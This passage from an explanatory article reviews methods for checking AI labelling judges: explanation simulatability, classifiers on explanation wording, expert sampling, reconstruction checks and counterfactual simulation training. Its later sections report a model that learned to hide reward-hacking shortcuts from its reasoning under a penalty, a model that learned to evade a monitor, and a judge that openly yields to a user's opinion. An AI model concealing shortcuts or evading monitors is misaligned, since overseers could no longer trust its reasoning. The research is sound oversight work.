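They also found that the explanations of more accurate models tended to be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training on preferences may contribute to this. For one small model, they looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that raters had accepted before seeing an explanation. With explanations, raters caught 72% of these errors before the model's preference training and 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may have become more convincing, but the errors that remain after training may also be harder to catch.

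Other studies disagree on whether explanations improve decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. They were right 72.5% of the time when they saw a model's answer and explanation, and 48.5% when they saw only its answer. The model alone scored 60%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports no meaningful gain in average accuracy, although explanations made people rely on the model more.

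*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a possible reason for such differences. It argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's recommendation, and that most kinds don't allow this, including those that describe how the AI reached its recommendation. An LSAT question contains the argument that the explanation is about, so a reader can check the explanation against it.

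The explanation that best helps a moderator predict labels may therefore not be the one that best helps them check those labels. "The post contains 'kill'" lets a moderator predict the first judge's labels perfectly but doesn't help them decide whether a particular post is a threat. "The writer threatens a man who is getting off a bus" points to the words that matter under the policy, whether or not they influenced the judge.

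### Signs of error in the wording

Ahtisham and colleagues asked whether software could find a language model's wrong labels from its explanations alone. They used 63 transcripts of real maths lessons, in which trained educators had labelled each teacher's remark with one of six kinds of teaching move or with none. Four models (GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then labelled the same remarks and gave a short explanation for each move they identified. This produced about 30,300 labels with explanations.

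The researchers then trained five standard classifiers to predict whether each label matched the educators' label. The only input was the explanation, converted to word counts that gave more weight to rarer words. The researchers used 80% of the labels for training and the other 20% for testing. The best classifier, a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, was right 81.1% of the time, with a precision of 0.807, a recall of 0.854 and an F1 score (which combines the two) of 0.830.

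The paper's abstract presents the recall as success in finding wrong labels, but its results section treats it as the share of *correct* labels that the classifier kept. The second reading fits the way the researchers coded the data. On that reading, the scores imply the following results for every 1,000 labels:

| | Classifier accepts | Classifier flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 461 | 79 | 540 |
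| Label wrong | 110 | 350 | 460 |

Keeping only the accepted labels would raise accuracy from 54% to 81%. About a fifth of the accepted labels would still be wrong, and people would have to review 43% of the total.

Several features of the wording distinguished right labels from wrong ones:

- **Hedging.** Words such as "might" and "could" were more common in explanations of wrong labels, about five times as common according to the abstract.
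- **Talk about thinking.** Words such as "think" and "realize" were about twice as common with wrong labels.
- **Causal words.** "Because", "therefore" and similar words appeared 0.18 times per 100 words with correct labels and 0.12 times with wrong ones.
- **Length.** Explanations of correct labels were shorter for most teaching moves. The exception was getting students to relate to each other's ideas, where a good explanation has to mention the teacher and at least two students.

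Words of contrast, such as "but" and "however", made no significant difference.

These are averages, and some of them can't account for much of the result. In explanations of about 20 words, a rate of 0.18 per 100 words means fewer than one in 25 contains a causal word. A single word can also be unreliable, as the paper's own example shows. Gemini explained a wrong label by writing that the teacher had rephrased a student's question about a measurement, which "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Ahtisham and colleagues treat "might" as a sign of doubt, but it seems to describe the lesson rather than Gemini's confidence. The explanation also contains "because", which should count in its favour.

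The words used to explain each teaching move are probably more informative. For example, restating means repeating a student's words exactly. Explanations of correct "restating" labels often contained "verbatim", while those of wrong ones often contained "clarify" or "rephrase". One explanation of a wrong label described a teacher who "repeats a key part for clarification, changing the words". A reader who knows the definition can see that the model misapplied it.

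The explanations don't have to be faithful for this to work. Ahtisham and colleagues say they don't assume that the explanations reflect how the models chose their labels. The classifier only needs the wording to differ between right and wrong labels. If a model tends to write a longer and vaguer justification when a remark is hard to classify, the length is a useful warning even if every reason is invented.

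The "kill" judge shows the opposite. Its explanations are perfectly faithful, but it writes the same sentence for the 40 correct "violent" labels as for the 60 wrong ones, so a classifier that uses only the explanations can't tell them apart. The classifier could learn that this sentence usually accompanies an error, but it would then flag all 100 labels, including the 40 correct ones.

A similar shortcut may have raised the scores in the classroom study. An explanation usually reveals which label it supports, and some labels are wrong much more often than others. A classifier could therefore do well by rejecting most explanations that mention pressing for reasoning, regardless of their quality. The researchers removed this shortcut by training a separate classifier for each teaching move. The F1 score was then 0.86 for pressing for accuracy but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning.

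The way the researchers divided the data may also have helped the classifier. They describe a random split that preserved the proportion of correct labels, but don't mention keeping all four models' explanations of a remark in the same set. The classifier may therefore have been trained on GPT-5's explanation of a remark and tested on o3's explanation of the same remark.

The method leaves out missed cases, because the models wrote explanations only when they found a teaching move. This matters for moves that models tend to overlook, such as remarks meant to keep the whole class together. Vanacore and Kizilcec found that these four models, given the same kind of prompt, identified only 8–25% of those remarks. In the violence example, the method would leave out the ten violent posts that the judge labelled "not violent".

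It still needs people to label thousands of training examples, and may need new examples when the model changes. Errors by GPT-5 and o3 were the easiest to detect, with F1 scores above 0.85, compared with 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues warn that wrong explanations may become harder to distinguish from correct ones as models write more fluently.

### Sending the doubtful labels to people

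An earlier study, *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), proposed a procedure that includes human correction. A language model labels each text and explains its label, a second model called a verifier scores how likely the label is to be right, and people relabel the texts with the lowest scores.

Their verifier used 70 features of the text (such as how readable it is), 7 of the label (such as the model's confidence in it) and 73 of the explanation, according to Megagon, a research laboratory involved in the study. Simulatability was only one of the explanation features. The verifier was better at finding wrong labels than a common method that uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers.

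Wang and colleagues also tested what to show the people doing the relabelling. Some saw only the text, some also saw the model's label, and some saw the text, the label and its explanation. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, people were most accurate when they saw the label and explanation. In a task about which side of an issue a text supports, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

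More help made people more accurate when the model's label was right, but seeing a wrong label made them less accurate, which the averages do not show. Adding the explanation to a wrong label neither reduced nor increased the harm. In this procedure, people receive the labels that the verifier considers most likely to be wrong, and those are the cases where seeing the label does the most damage. It seems safer to let people decide before showing them the model's label.

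### A sample checked by experts

A company can find out how often its labels are right without using explanations at all. Suppose it picks 200 of a judge's labels at random, and experts apply the policy to the same posts. They find that 186 labels are right, which is 93%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The judge's accuracy is therefore probably between 89.5% and 96.5%. This range doesn't depend on how the judge reaches its labels or what it writes about them. Halving the margin of error would take 800 posts.

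The "kill" judge would also score about 93% on such a sample, so the company should count the errors separately for each label. The judge would label about 20 of 200 random posts "violent", and about eight of those labels would be right, which is an accuracy of 40% with a margin of error of about 21 points. If the experts checked 100 posts that the judge had labelled "violent", drawn from a large platform, the margin would be just under 10 points.

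Violent posts that the judge has missed are harder to find, because they make up only one post in 100. A random sample of 200 posts would contain two on average, with about a 13% chance of containing none.

The experts should not see the judge's labels before they decide, because an expert who starts from the judge's answer may end up confirming it. Wrong labels did harm in the study by Wang and colleagues. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports that help from a language model changes which labels people give on subjective tasks, and that this can affect researchers' conclusions even when people have approved every label.

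Experts can also be wrong. If they misjudge 5% of the posts, the judge's real accuracy could differ from the measured one by up to 5 points, on top of the sampling error, and checking more posts wouldn't fix this. The result also applies only to posts like those in the sample, so it would not have revealed what would happen on the gaming forum, even though this was obvious from the judge's stated rule.

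### Rebuilding the text from its label

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, proposes a check for when researchers have no human labels they can trust. Hansen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, notes that human labellers can be subjective, inconsistent and tired, and that people paid to label text online may be using language models themselves.

Her idea is that a good label should help to recreate the text. If a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report as negative, it should be able to write other negative passages of the same kind that resemble the original. The check works as follows:

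1. The model labels the original text.
2. The model writes many new texts to fit that label. The prompt also describes the original's general subject, style and length.
3. Software converts all the texts into numerical representations and measures how similar each new text is to the original. The average is the test score.
4. To set a pass mark, the researcher puts newly generated texts in place of the original and repeats the comparison. The label fails if the real text scores lower than 95% of these substitutes.

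In symbols, if *y* is the original text, *ŷ*ᵢ is one of *N* new texts and sim is their cosine similarity, then:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ sim(*y*, *ŷ*ᵢ)

For the bank passage, the label "negative" passed narrowly, scoring 0.623 against a pass mark of 0.620. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrongly answered that the passage discussed investments, the score was 0.545, below the pass mark of 0.590, so the check caught the mistake.

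There is an obvious risk of circularity, since the model is helping to check itself. Hansen therefore requires two properties before the result counts:

- **Annotation backtranslation.** If the model writes a text for a label and then labels that text, it should return the same label. Hansen requires this at least 90% of the time.
- **Separation.** Texts that the model writes for different labels must not be too similar. Otherwise a new text could resemble the original whichever label the model started from.

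The first requirement can expose categories that are too fine. When Hansen offered five levels of sentiment instead of three, the model labelled a news headline about Bitcoin "mostly negative". But when the model wrote new texts that were meant to be mostly negative, it gave only 7% of them that label, so the check could not validate the result.

A model can pass every part of the check even if all its labels are wrong. Suppose it labels every positive text "negative" and vice versa, and also swaps the two words when it writes. It labels a cheerful original "negative". When asked for negative texts, it writes cheerful ones, which resemble the original. It then labels those "negative" too, so backtranslation succeeds, and the texts it writes for the two labels are still clearly different.

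Hansen considers this highly unlikely because the errors would have to cancel out in both directions. A complete reversal seems far-fetched, but a shared misunderstanding is easier to imagine. If a model takes "violent" to mean "contains the word 'kill'", it may write posts containing "kill" when asked for violent ones, and then label them violent. The post about killing the lights could pass because the same mistake affects both steps.

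Hansen also compared the check with human labels of financial news sentences as positive, negative or neutral for investors. The labellers all agreed on each sentence in one set, but only 50–66% of them agreed on each sentence in the other. The table combines her results for sentences that met both requirements.

| | Model's labels that matched the human label | Model's labels that differed |
|---|---|---|
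| Full human agreement | 64 of 77 passed | 5 of 7 passed |
| Low human agreement | 40 of 53 passed | 16 of 29 passed |

Of the labels that matched the human ones, 80% passed, but so did 58% of those that differed. Passing is therefore only weak evidence that people would accept a label. Hansen argues that the model was sometimes right and the people wrong. In one case, everyone labelled a sentence about €30 million in restructuring costs as neutral, while the model labelled it negative, which is a reasonable view of how investors might react. But if neither people nor the model define the right answer, we can't tell from these disagreements which of them was wrong.

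The check is also hard to use for content moderation, because a model may recognise hate speech but refuse to write it. Hansen acknowledges this limit, which could also apply to threats of violence.

Because these checks miss different errors, a company could use several of them on the same judge.

| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels from explanations | Explanations that mislead about new cases, and bad rules if the reader knows the standard | Wrong labels if the reader doesn't know the standard, and unmentioned cues that the counterfactuals don't vary |
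| Classifier that reads explanations | Labels whose explanations resemble those of earlier errors | Errors with ordinary explanations, and missed cases that have no explanation |
| Random sample checked by experts | How often labels are wrong, overall and for each common label | Which unchecked labels are wrong, why they are wrong, and most rare errors |
| Rebuilding the text from its label | Some wrong labels, and categories that the model uses inconsistently | A misunderstanding that affects both labelling and writing |

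## Training models to give explanations that predict their behaviour

A company that finds its judge's explanations misleading could try to train the judge to give better ones by rewarding an explanation whenever a predictor, after reading it, correctly guesses the judge's answer to another question. Simulatability would then be a training goal as well as a test, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

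### From a proposal to a training method

The idea dates back to at least *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (William_S, 2017), which proposed overseeing AI systems using explanations that generalise. Informed oversight is the problem of discouraging an AI system from forbidden actions when it's hard to tell from an action alone whether it was forbidden. Another proposal by the same person, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* (Saunders), credits Paul Christiano with describing the problem. Explanations that generalise should help because an overseer can check them against what the system does in other cases.

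In 2024 Yanda Chen, who had led the first study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tried a version of this training with new colleagues. According to Hase and Potts, Chen's team created artificial reasoning that was consistent with a model's reasoning on an original question, then trained the model on it. But if a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, consistent reasoning about penguins would conclude that they can fly too. After training on that reasoning, the model's explanation would predict its answer about penguins only because the model had learned to give a wrong one.

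### How the reward works

Hase and Potts reward correct predictions directly, in a method they call counterfactual simulation training. In one of their examples, a woman has eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning. The question is whether this was morally unacceptable, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answers no, but it answers yes when the user gives no opinion. Training on such a case works as follows:

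1. The judge answers the question with the user's opinion and again without it, writing its reasoning each time.
2. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first question, the judge's reasoning and its answer, and guesses the judge's answer to the second. It also guesses without seeing the reasoning.
3. If the guess with the reasoning is right, the reasoning becomes a good example. If it is wrong, the reasoning becomes a bad example, and an untrained copy of the judge rewrites it up to ten times until the predictor guesses correctly.
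4. Training makes the good examples more likely and the bad ones less likely. The whole process then repeats, for up to six rounds.

For an input *x*, let *r*⁺ and *y*⁺ be the good reasoning and its answer, and *r*⁻ and *y*⁻ the bad ones. Training minimises:

loss = −*R* log *p*(*r*⁺, *y*⁺ | *x*) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *p*(*r*⁻, *y*⁻ | *x*) + ε)

Here *p* is the probability that the judge produces that text, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight *R* is 5 when the reasoning changed the predictor's guess from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so these cases count for more.

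Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion about the doughnut but justified its answer by moral standards. After training, it reasoned that it would normally answer yes, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no. The model still gives in to the user, and Hase and Potts reward it for admitting this rather than for resisting.

### Large gains on cues and small ones elsewhere

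The main experiments use 12 cues, including the user's opinion, a professor's view and a hidden comment marking one option as correct. Hase and Potts trained on six cues and kept the other six for testing. On general exam questions, the training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answer 35% of the time and the test cues 16%.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here. If a cue changes 35 of 100 answers, a predictor that never expects a change is right 65% of the time without detecting anything. Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean:

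G-mean = √(share of changed answers detected × share of unchanged answers recognised)

A predictor that never expects a change has a G-mean of zero. Training gpt-oss-120b raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets, which covered sentence pairs, legal questions and two kinds of moral judgement. On the sentence pairs, the predictor detected 87% of the changed answers, up from 12%, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of the unchanged ones.

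Simpler methods were much less effective. The best prompt, which told Qwen3 235B exactly how the test worked, raised its G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Asking gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer made almost no difference. An earlier training method that teaches models to mention cues gained 5 points, compared with 27 for the new one. Reinforcement learning without the rewriting step took more than ten hours to reach a score that training with rewriting reached in two.

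The second kind of counterfactual was a related question written by a language model, for example one that asks for the least of something instead of the most. The gains on these questions were small. On the sentence pairs, the predictor's advantage from reading the reasoning rose from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points, and on one set of moral judgements it rose from 1.5 to 3. On the other moral judgements and the legal questions, predictions improved because the answers became easier to guess, with or without the reasoning. On general exam questions, predictions got slightly worse.

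One reason for the difference is that the counterfactual for a cue is always the same question without the cue, so the judge can practically write down the answer to the test, as it did with the doughnut. A related question, by contrast, could differ from the original in almost any way. Hase and Potts tried putting the cue only in the counterfactual, so that the judge had to explain in advance how it would react. The judge could only guess which cue to discuss, and its reasoning didn't help when it guessed wrong. A moderator who wants to know how the violence judge will treat a boxer has much the same problem, because the original post gives the judge no reason to mention sport.

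### Gains from ordinary training

Explanations may also become more predictive when training does not reward this, as happened in the later training of the Olmo 3 models. These stages used example conversations, pairs of better and worse replies, and rewards for tasks such as maths and coding, where software can check the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that the normalised gain rose over these stages at both sizes tested, 7 and 32 billion parameters, whether or not the model wrote out extended reasoning. The exception was an extra round of example conversations, which lowered the gain for the models without extended reasoning.

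OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that ordinary training always has this effect. It reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, and concludes from this and other trends that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This is compatible with the findings of Mayne and colleagues, who mostly scored explanations written for users by models with no obvious motive to hide anything. A model can get better at explaining itself while also getting better at controlling what it reveals.

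### Better explanations or simpler behaviour

A judge can raise its score by describing its behaviour better or by changing its behaviour to fit the description. The judge that labelled all 1,000 posts correctly explained each "violent" label by quoting the post's most violent word, and readers who took "kill" as its rule predicted 93% of its labels. After training, it might write better explanations, or it might label posts violent exactly when they contain "kill". In the second case, readers would predict every label, but 70 of the labels would be wrong.

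Subtracting a baseline would not reveal this. A sensible predictor without explanations expects correct labels, so it would correctly predict 100% of the judge's labels before training and 93% afterwards. The simulatability gain would rise from −7 to +7 points even though the judge had become less accurate.

Hase and Potts have some evidence against this for cues. Predictions made without the reasoning hardly improved, so the answers had not simply become easier to guess. They also included the judge's own answers to the counterfactuals in the training examples to keep those answers stable, and accuracy usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 points. But a judge can keep the same accuracy while changing which questions it gets wrong. It could also have begun to follow its stated rule even if predictions made without the reasoning did not improve. On two of the datasets with related questions,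 the answers had clearly become easier to predict without the reasoning.

The judge's behaviour can easily shift with the weight *R*. Reasoning can correct the predictor's guess only when that guess would otherwise be wrong, which happens mostly when a cue has changed the judge's answer. A large weight therefore rewards the judge for following the cue as well as for admitting to it. Hase and Potts found that weights above 5 could make the judge follow cues more often, while a weight of 5 kept the rate roughly constant in large models. A lower weight could reduce that rate while improving predictions.

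A company could check for such shifts directly by running the old and new versions of its judge on the same posts. If many labels have changed, experts should look at the posts affected. Following a stated rule more closely can be an improvement only if the rule is right.

### Predictors and questions held back from training

A judge could also learn to suit one predictor. If a certain phrase makes that predictor expect a different answer, the judge could learn to use the phrase in the right cases, even if it means nothing to a moderator. To detect this, a company could score the explanations with predictors that were not used in training. If training raises the gain from 12 to 25 points for the original predictor but leaves it at 12 for the others, the judge has learned to suit only the original predictor. At least some of the other predictors should be people, since Hong and Roth found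 that language models were poor at reproducing people's guesses.

The experiments don't rule out this problem. Hase and Potts got good results with Qwen3 235B and with two versions of DeepSeek as predictors, so the method doesn't depend on one particular predictor. But each experiment appears to have used the same predictor to supply the reward and to measure the result. The published examples are in plain English, which makes a private code unlikely, though a predictor could still respond to a stock phrase differently from a person.

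They tested on new questions much more thoroughly. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model, on general exam questions with cues, then measured its G-mean on three other datasets.

| Dataset | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| General exam questions (used in training) | 51% | 79% |
| School science | 55% | 90% |
| Moral judgements | 36% | 64% |
| Medical exams | 25% | 72% |

The improvement also carried over to the six cues that Hase and Potts had kept for testing, so the judge had learned more than a stock admission for each training cue. On the test cues, gpt-oss-120b reached 81% with rewriting and about 67% with reinforcement learning alone.

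Training worked less well for cues that count against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3 235B on four of these cues. It reached a perfect score on the training examples, but its score on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%. A company that looked only at the training score would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Training on either cues or related questions also did not improve predictions on the other.

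A company that trains its judge this way should therefore hold out whole kinds of change for testing, as well as individual posts. For example, it might train on changes to cues about the author and test on changes to dates. It should also avoid using the same test repeatedly to choose between versions of the judge, because the winning version may happen to suit that test.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

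Rewards can also make explanations less honest. In a small Google training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without properly doing the task, accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

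Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 112 of them. If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 1,260 at the end and didn't mention about 459. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen about fourfold, while anyone counting suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably made it mention them less often.

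Counterfactual simulation training also puts optimization pressure on the reasoning, but in a different direction. The table compares the two for cases where a cue may have influenced an answer.

| What happened | Penalty for admissions | Reward for correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The cue changed the answer, and the reasoning admits it | Discouraged | Encouraged |
| The cue changed the answer, and the reasoning doesn't mention it | No penalty | Discouraged |
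| The cue made no difference, but the reasoning claims it did | Discouraged | Discouraged |
| The cue made no difference, and the reasoning doesn't mention it | No penalty | Encouraged |

A judge can always avoid the penalty by not mentioning the cue, but under the reward for prediction, leaving out a cue that mattered lowers its reward, provided that the counterfactuals test that cue. This advantage could disappear if a developer combined the two, because penalising any answer whose reasoning admitted to following the user's opinion would again encourage the judge to leave that out. Hase and Potts did not train for correct answers at the same time as they trained for prediction.

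Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward informative reasoning without using a predictor, so the model can't learn to suit one. Their method rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. It improved monitoring in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. The damage in Google's run might therefore be reversible. But reasoning that simply states the answer also has high mutual information with it, so a good score on this measure alone would not show that the reasoning helps anyone predict a new case.
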